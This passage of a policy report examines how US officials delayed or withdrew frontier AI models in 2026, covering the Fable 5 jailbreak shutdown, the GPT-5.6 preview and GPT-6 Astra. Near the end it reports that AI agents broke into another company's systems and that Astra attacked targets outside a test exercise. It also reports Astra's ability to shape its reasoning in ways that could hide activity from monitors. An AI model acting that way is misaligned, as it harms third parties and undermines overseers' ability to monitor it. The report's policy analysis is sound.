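On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, later wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. The Axios source denied that the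 company had refused to fix the problem.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under its terms, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

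The letter did not mention American users, but Lutnick apparently meant to cut them off too. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its code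 or trained parameters. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so what is known of the government's reasons comes mostly from what officials said afterwards. They considered Mythos more capable than any other model on the market, so they thought a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous than the same weakness in another model's. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject in their talks.

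Officials had another reason to distrust Anthropic. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn that company's access without being threatened.

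Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon had obtained nothing special. On June 12 it wrote that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in tests. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

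Anthropic also said it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones, so a jailbreak could succeed without exposing anything dangerous. It said Amazon's technique got requests in this margin past the classifiers but did not reach the abilities that set Mythos apart.

If that is correct, the bypass did little harm by itself. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone would find a more serious one, since UK AISI had quickly made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But that concern applies to Fable 5's safeguards in general, and officials could have raised it before June 9.

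Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it had a new product to protect, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and chose the models for the comparison. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the controls, according to IAPP. While the model was still offline, CNAS considered the severity of the jailbreak unresolved. None of the officials' accounts includes a test result that contradicts Anthropic's comparison.

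Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be setting. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that every safeguard in use fails against some narrow ones. It wrote that requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

The administration told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, so most launches would be exempt. This partly answers Anthropic's argument, but frontier developers are all trying to build models at that level, and the argument would apply to each of them once they reached it.

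### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials from several agencies. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA judged those changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. The agency heads then gradually approved them.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve each of its users. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

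Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when customers regained access.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented." The bureau runs the Commerce Department's export controls. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had promised to search for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Fable 5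 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 access for its other partners, including those abroad.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards, from before the shutdown, and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This verdict comes only from Anthropic, and CAISI was reportedly told that same month to pause its public reports. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker. The unnamed US official's account, in which CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes, makes the shutdown look more justified. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a specific flaw that needs a better fix, but each side emphasized the facts that favored it.

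### Did testing delay Fable 5?

The Fable 5 case does not support the first two of the four premises in the charge of delay. Anthropic released the model on the date it had given officials, so government testing did not hold up the launch and, as far as outsiders can tell, general release was not late. Customers instead lost about 19 days of use after they already had the model.

The third premise, that the government was the cause, is much easier to establish for the interruption. Anthropic did not want to withdraw Fable 5 and said so publicly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and "moved to fix or pause access". A voluntary pause might have been shorter, but the model would still have gone offline at the government's request.

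It is less clear whether a government test led to the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an administration official said on the day of the order that the Commerce Department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on who had made the evaluation, he said this was CAISI's role in the department.

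It is unclear from Kessler's answer whether CAISI tested the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter. He sent it less than a day after Jassy's call, which left enough time for a quick attempt to reproduce the finding but probably not for a thorough comparison with other models. Another official said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention. If some of those tests came before the letter, government testing contributed to the interruption, but it took place after release and was prompted by a company's report.

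As for the fourth premise, 19 days would be about a fifth of the three-month profitable period in Ball's argument, or 4% to 6% of a model's life if it lasts 10 to 15 months. Both losses are larger than any in the earlier examples of a 10-day test. Customers could still pay for Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, so the company did not lose all the revenue from those days. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who thought the restrictions would be bad for American technology firms if they were more than a "temporary blip". The restrictions on Fable 5 were fairly short, but they showed foreign customers that the US government could end their access overnight.

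### Did the earlier tests fail?

The think tank CEPA emphasises that both governments had reviewed Fable 5 before release, yet it went offline within 24 hours of a company's complaint. By this account, testing before release did not protect Anthropic from a recall. CEPA describes the model as "reviewed and cleared", which may overstate the role of the tests, because neither government's testing institute has the power to clear a model. The only evidence that anyone in government cleared it is Anthropic's claim of explicit approval.

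The testers had identified the risk of jailbreaks, however. Anthropic described UK AISI's unfinished jailbreak as potentially broader than Amazon's, and anyone in the US government could have read about it on launch day. Officials and the company had never agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model, and more days of testing would not have settled that.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for such cases. They would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity before officials chose a response. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's proposed scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily people can obtain it. If Anthropic's comparison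 with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure.

Alternatively, testing may have helped to end the shutdown. The order of events supports this, since the controls were lifted after CAISI and the NSA had examined the repairs and were satisfied. But the agencies also prolonged the shutdown when they tested the first repairs and rejected them, and relations between the two sides may have mattered as much as the results. According to Wingrove and Metz, Amodei took a less active part in the later talks with the Commerce Department, which reduced friction. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The tests probably gave officials a defensible reason to lift the controls,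 but it is impossible to say how many days they saved.

The settlement makes a dispute before launch more likely next time. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have Anthropic engineers work alongside the testers. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. After Fable 5, developers have good reason to wait for the government's answer before releasing a model, and that wait would count as a delay.

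## Why was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 held back?

OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. About 20 companies got a limited preview on June 26, 2026, and ordinary customers got the model 13 days later, on July 9. This is the clearest case of a government delaying the launch of a frontier model, though OpenAI might have spent some of those days on its own testing anyway. No published test result explains the request. Officials seem to have made the request because the model was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos models, and because they had not yet decided how to review such a model.

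### From the first briefings to general release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the preview began, including at White House meetings that Sam Altman attended in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Four private organisations had also begun attacking the model's safeguards on June 3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). One software executive quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) had been testing the model "for months" by launch day.

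Two White House offices, one run by the national cyber director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of partners at first. The date of the request is not public. According to Axios, the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

Altman told his staff about the plan on Wednesday, June 24. That day he also spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays a story in The Information, describes a tenser conversation. OpenAI had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials, but Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from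 more agencies.

The preview began that Friday. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20. Some people who had been testing the model may have lost access as a result. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, later wrote about a period "when we lost access to 5.6", though he didn't give the reason.

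CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the testers' questions, according to Axios. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the release date that night. By then the company was also extending the preview to other countries, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. GPT-5.6 became generally available on Thursday, July 9.

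### How long was the delay?

The simplest estimate of the delay is 13 days, from June 26 to July 9. It assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. OpenAI has not published its original plan, so the actual release date is the only known date in the calculation. The table shows how the delay changes under different assumptions.

| What OpenAI might have done without the request | General release | Delay |
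| --- | --- | --- |
| Released the model a week before the preview | June 19 | 20 days |
| Released it on the day the preview began | June 26 | 13 days |
| Held its own one-week preview | July 3 | 6 days |
| Held its own two-week preview | July 10 | 0 days |

There is some evidence that OpenAI would have held a preview anyway. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's own reasons for a "phased release": the model was much more capable than its predecessor, and tests cannot cover every way people might misuse it. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. Two weeks from June 26 is July 10, a day after the actual release. Testing by the four private organisations lasted more than a month, so it was still under way in early July, and OpenAI says it dealt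 with everything they found before launch.

OpenAI may not have needed that time, however. When it announced the two weeks of testing, it already knew the preview would probably last about that long, so it may have been making use of the wait. It also kept testing after July 9, so it was willing to sell the model while people were still looking for weaknesses. And it complained that the government's process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders", which would be odd if the model was not going to be ready for another two weeks.

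The delay could also have been longer than 13 days if the talks pushed back the preview. Lutnick's call came only two days before the preview started, so the call can't have delayed it for long, but OpenAI had already been in discussions with officials for weeks. No source mentions an earlier launch date. A delay of several days to two weeks seems most likely.

The full 13 days would be about 14% of the three-month profitable period in Dean Ball's argument, or 3% to 4% of a model's life if it lasts 10 to 15 months. The delay probably affected OpenAI's research less than its sales. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were already using the model heavily during internal testing, and that daily output per person was more than twice the highest level seen with GPT-5.5. None of the reports mentions any limit on researchers' use of the model during the preview.

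### Did a test result cause the request?

No source names a test result that led to the request. An unpublished result could exist, because CAISI had reportedly been told that month to stop publishing its findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on CAISI's cyber tests, but the one for GPT-5.6 reports outside cyber results only from UK AISI and Irregular, a private security company.

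UK AISI did find serious weaknesses. Over several rounds, it reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

The end of the hold on July 9 is hard to explain if these jailbreaks were the reason for it. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it had released GPT-5.5 in April when the institute had not finished checking the company's fixes. US officials may have been satisfied with the specific fixes, but no account of the talks mentions the British findings.

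### Was the model too capable?

Axios' source said the government stepped in because of GPT-5.6's general level of ability, which the source described as "Mythos-like". According to the source, the government wanted to be sure that such capable models had adequate safeguards.

Published tests mostly support the comparison. In UK AISI's tests, Sol, the most capable of GPT-5.6's three versions, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten (one of ten in the results published when GPT-5.5 launched). The institute thought Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks once it had a way in. But the security company Irregular found Sol equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5.

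OpenAI also published results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get toward turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

| Model | ExploitBench score | On sale to ordinary customers just before the preview? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9% | No |
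| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.2% | No |

OpenAI replied that Sol did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI ran Sol for days against widely used software, including the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and built some components of an attack, but never a complete one. OpenAI therefore rated Sol "High", one step below Critical and the same rating it had given GPT-5.5.

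Sol could match Mythos Preview on a demanding test and still fall short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is very high. The government had not agreed to use that threshold. Officials were comparing GPT-5.6 with Mythos, and by that comparison it was reasonable to worry about the model.

But the models' capabilities can't explain the whole request. OpenAI limited all three versions at the government's request, although the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out that two of them, Terra and Luna, did not advance the frontier. Luna scored lower on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which anyone could already buy, so keeping it from the public for 13 days did little to stop hackers. OpenAI may have preferred to launch the three together, but if officials were worried only about dangerous abilities, they had little reason to include Luna.

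A second problem is GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that OpenAI updated on June 22. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that the White House made no visible objection. Officials may have cared about who could use a model as well as what it could do. OpenAI released the update as part of its work with cybersecurity companies and researchers, but it planned to give GPT-5.6 to everyone.

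### A review without a procedure

OpenAI blamed the timing. On June 26, agencies were still designing the voluntary review that Trump had ordered. OpenAI said it was accepting the preview as a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop the new framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

Lutnick's call fits this explanation, because he reportedly wanted more agencies to approve the model, which suggests nobody had decided in advance whose approval was enough. OpenAI had been talking to officials for a month. With a settled procedure, it could have learned in May which agencies needed to test GPT-5.6 and asked them to start then. Instead it got the warning two days before the preview.

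GPT-5.6's release ended up much like the one the order describes, in which the government gets access up to 30 days before selected partners do. Officials had previews for about a month, and approved partners then had the model for 13 days, making roughly six weeks in all. But the previews may have been little more than demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the first month officials spent testing.

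Officials probably singled out the model because of its cyber ability. The lack of a procedure better explains why they intervened so late, why they included the weaker versions and why OpenAI couldn't tell customers exactly how long they would have to wait.

### How voluntary was the request?

OpenAI publicly described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's treatment, but its account of the arrangement varied by audience. Its public statement said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Its executives told reporters that the company sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The Information reported on a memo in which Altman told employees that, until the preview ended, officials would decide on access "customer by customer".

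The memo is probably the most accurate of the three, because Altman was explaining to his own employees why they couldn't launch the product. He also wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was not its preferred long-term approach. The company said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

The White House denied that there was any approval process. After Axios reported the green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. The official cited the June 2 order, which rules out mandatory licensing. Yet OpenAI said that it had received a green light from US government leadership, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

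The official may have been right about the law. None of these accounts mentions a legal order against OpenAI, or a rule it would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But on June 12 Lutnick had used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, and it was still unavailable two weeks later. So when he called Altman with a warning, he didn't need to threaten anything. OpenAI could reasonably expect that refusing would hurt it more than a two-week wait.

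OpenAI also had something to gain from agreeing. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* points out that the government's involvement gave the company political cover if something later went wrong. The same article cautions that much of what is known about the request, especially Lutnick's warning, comes from Altman's account to staff and from unnamed sources. If the warning was milder than reported, OpenAI had more freedom to refuse. Even so, officials were approving customers one at a time, which is more than offering advice.

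### Did CAISI slow the launch or make it possible?

The two White House offices asked for the limit, and Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, asked for wider approval. CAISI did not request the limit, and there is no evidence that it recommended such a request. Its tests then became part of the process that led to general release.

Government testing almost certainly delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 for at least part of the 13-day preview. OpenAI wanted to launch broadly, officials wanted more testing first, and the go-ahead came after CAISI had done it. Testing can account for at most 11 of the 13 days, because the go-ahead came on July 7 and OpenAI took two more days to launch.

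It is harder to tell whether the tests improved the model. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, but he didn't describe them. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period", and by July 9 it considered them sufficient for general release.

The July card also describes a more cautious approach to cyber requests. Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but they also blocked some harmless work. OpenAI let customers retry blocked requests on a weaker model. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adopted this approach during the preview, or whether the government had asked for it.

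OpenAI's monitoring system performed about the same on difficult cybersecurity test cases in June and July, catching 81.6% of the dangerous ones in the June results and 80.6% in the July results. OpenAI had also blocked the best universal jailbreak found by its automated testing before the preview started. Any improvement during the 13 days therefore probably came from fixing particular jailbreaks or blocking more borderline requests. OpenAI's private testers and UK AISI were also reporting problems at the time, so it is unknown how much CAISI contributed.

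Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He said its testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go "much smoother". He had good reason to be polite about officials who would soon review his next model, but OpenAI had openly criticised the process two weeks earlier, so his praise has some value.

Without CAISI, officials would still have worried about a Mythos-like model, but they would have had to accept OpenAI's own results or wait for another agency to test it. The Fable 5 case suggests they would not have accepted a company's results alone. CAISI probably shortened the hold once the White House had decided on it. It might have prevented most of the delay if officials had asked for the same tests in early June, when OpenAI was already showing them the model.

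## Have releases since August 2026 been held back, and by whom?

OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for part of August 2026 and released it on September 3. The evidence suggests that the delay was OpenAI's own decision. None of the company statements and news stories discussed below mentions a government request to delay Astra, or to delay Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1. These sources don't cover the launches of Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9) or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they leave open whether anyone held those back.

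In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had examined them. It dropped the request in October.

### What the dates show

"Unknown" in this table means that these sources don't give the information.

| Model | Release in 2026 | US access before release | UK AISI access before release | Developer's statement about timing |
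| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, approved partners only | Reported, no date | None | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Planned on August 7, no date | Yes, no date | OpenAI delayed parts of the release itself |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

These dates put some limits on how long a federal review could have lasted. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) describes the White House's August 4 meeting on the finished framework. Mythos 5.1 came out 28 days after that meeting. OpenAI wrote on August 7 that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and released the model 27 days later.

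If the companies submitted their models only after those dates, neither gave the government the full 30 days the framework allows. But officials may have had the models earlier. OpenAI had shown them GPT-5.6 about a month before its preview.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

That summer, while attempting a cyber test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure.

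OpenAI's Astra model did unusually well on internal tests of coding and hacking. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber risk, which GPT-5.6 had not reached. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring for dangerous behaviour whenever the model was used as an agent.

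The slowdown affected research as well as the launch. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, reports that many of the company's computing jobs were still paused. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, was also on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

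OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks. OpenAI now considered the safeguards strong enough for a launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence for the Critical rating. Experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, it had found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol had run for days against similar targets without completing an attack.

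The results of outside testing were somewhat less alarming. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The safeguards also improved. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. These figures measure the models without the extra filters that customers encounter. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the work in August, so the figures don't show what the delay achieved.

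### Was it really OpenAI's decision?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that "OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". This is weak evidence by itself that the delay was voluntary, because the White House had also described its dealings with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 as voluntary while officials were approving that model's customers one by one.

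OpenAI's own behaviour is more convincing. With GPT-5.6, it said publicly that the government had asked for the limits, and it complained about them. With Astra, it gave a technical reason of its own and also paused a large training run for later versions, which had nothing to do with the launch. If OpenAI had been covering for a government request to delay Astra, it would have had little reason to delay later versions too.

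The government could still have influenced the decision without asking for anything. OpenAI had seen officials force Fable 5 offline in June and had just been through the GPT-5.6 preview, so it could reasonably expect trouble if it released a more dangerous model without better safeguards. It also announced the slowdown only three days after the White House meeting on the federal framework.

But OpenAI's own rules already required a slowdown, as Axios points out, and the Hugging Face break-in gave the company another reason to tighten security. Those rules are voluntary, and developers can change them. In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones kept going. OpenAI could have made the same argument, but it slowed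 down anyway. Fear of the government may have made that choice easier, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

### How long was Astra delayed?

OpenAI has not said when it originally planned to release Astra. If Astra would otherwise have launched on August 7, the day OpenAI announced the slowdown, the delay was 27 days. The slowdown alone probably caused a shorter delay, because OpenAI was still testing the model at the time. The earlier 14-day training pause may also have delayed the launch, which could bring the total to as much as 41 days.

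Government testing probably accounted for very little of the delay. OpenAI said on September 1 that the safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. It declined to give a release date on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It could have been waiting for officials to finish testing, but it was also still running new attacks on the safeguards itself. Waiting for the government added at most about two days, unless OpenAI had decided the safeguards were sufficient well before it said so.

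The August slowdown increased *P* in the delay formula, so a government test could have run for most of the month without delaying the launch.

This may help explain why Astra reached ordinary customers without a government-imposed preview, even though OpenAI rated it more dangerous than GPT-5.6. OpenAI did restrict Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders. Officials have not said why they didn't impose a preview, but these limits may have reassured them. The federal framework, which did not exist in June, may have done so too.

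### British testers still ran short of time

UK AISI tested Astra before its release, but OpenAI's system card doesn't say when the institute got access. A British government spokesperson told ITPro shortly after the launch that the institute had tested the model "only last week", which suggests testing continued until close to the release date.

The institute did not have time to complete its tests of whether people could effectively monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. It told OpenAI that "a limited amount of testing time" had limited the depth of its analysis. Apollo Research had the model for only three days, with full-speed access for two of them. OpenAI's weeks of extra safety work evidently did not give outside testers much time, perhaps because they received a version of the model only near the end.

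UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. For example, it tried to insert malicious code into other people's open-source software.

Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently on a real network. UK AISI was still testing this when it wrote its summary for OpenAI's system card.

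UK AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This ability could help Astra hide what it was doing from a monitor, but the institute did not test whether Astra would succeed.

OpenAI released Astra with these questions unresolved, so the British test did not hold up the release. The company had slowed down because of its own evaluations and expert assessments, not because of the British test. The British results it published cover Astra's behaviour and how easily people can monitor it.

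Less is known about testing by the US government. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies, but the main text of the system card does not mention any American agency. A US agency may still have tested the model without publicizing it, since CAISI had stopped publishing reports.

### Why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left UK AISI out. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials suspected American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration.

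OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra at about the same time, so a general ban on sharing models with Britain is an unlikely explanation. A grudge against the institute doesn't explain it well either. The institute had caught AI agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory in August, but OpenAI kept cooperating even though some of the agents were its own.

Anthropic may have been cautious about giving Mythos 5.1 to foreigners. The model has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models, and the US government had put export controls on its predecessor, Mythos 5, in June. Another European body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, also did not get Mythos 5.1, though it began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Caution about foreign access fits the known facts best, but Anthropic has not confirmed that this was the reason.

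Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that draws on the Telegraph and Politico, gives another reason. It says Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after a request from the White House. But it dates the request to late September, and Anthropic had launched the model on September 1. The request can explain the missing test only if officials had raised the matter privately weeks earlier. It could also have led Anthropic to keep withholding the model from the institute after the launch.

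Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the episode "just the start of what is to come", and thought a British AI strategy could not depend on UK AISI for more than two years. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

### The request that Americans test first

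The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle. The request became public on September 25. Officials wanted time to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a different reason: "Because they're American companies". Kommersant adds that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. It also cites Politico as reporting that the companies did not object to the request.

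The two reasons would justify waits of different lengths. A model like Astra can find unknown flaws in important software, so American agencies could reasonably want to fix their own systems before anyone abroad had access. A short head start would be enough for that. But if the reason is the companies' nationality, the British could be asked to wait indefinitely.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. None of the four launches in the table took place between the first report of the request and the report of its reversal, so the request probably had little effect on them unless officials had made it privately much earlier.

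### Would testing in sequence delay launches?

The developer waits only for the slower of the American and British testers if they work at the same time, but waits for both testing periods if the British can't start until the Americans have finished.

The table below uses the earlier invented example, in which a developer has 25 days of its own work left, government testing starts on day 2, and repairs take one day. In the table, UK AISI tests for eight days, the longest known British testing window.

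| Arrangement | Launch | Delay | Time for UK AISI before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-day American test, British test at the same time | Day 33 | 8 days | 8 days |
| 30-day American test, then the British test | Day 41 | 16 days | 8 days |
| 30-day American test, launch without waiting for the British | Day 33 | 8 days | 1 day at most |
| 10-day American test, then the British test | Day 25 | 0 days | 8 days |

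Testing in sequence can therefore double the delay, but only if the American review is long and the developer then waits for the British test. The developer probably wouldn't wait, so a long American review would more likely lead to a release without British testing than to another week's delay. UK AISI can't block a launch. OpenAI released Astra before the institute had finished testing it, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with no British test at all.

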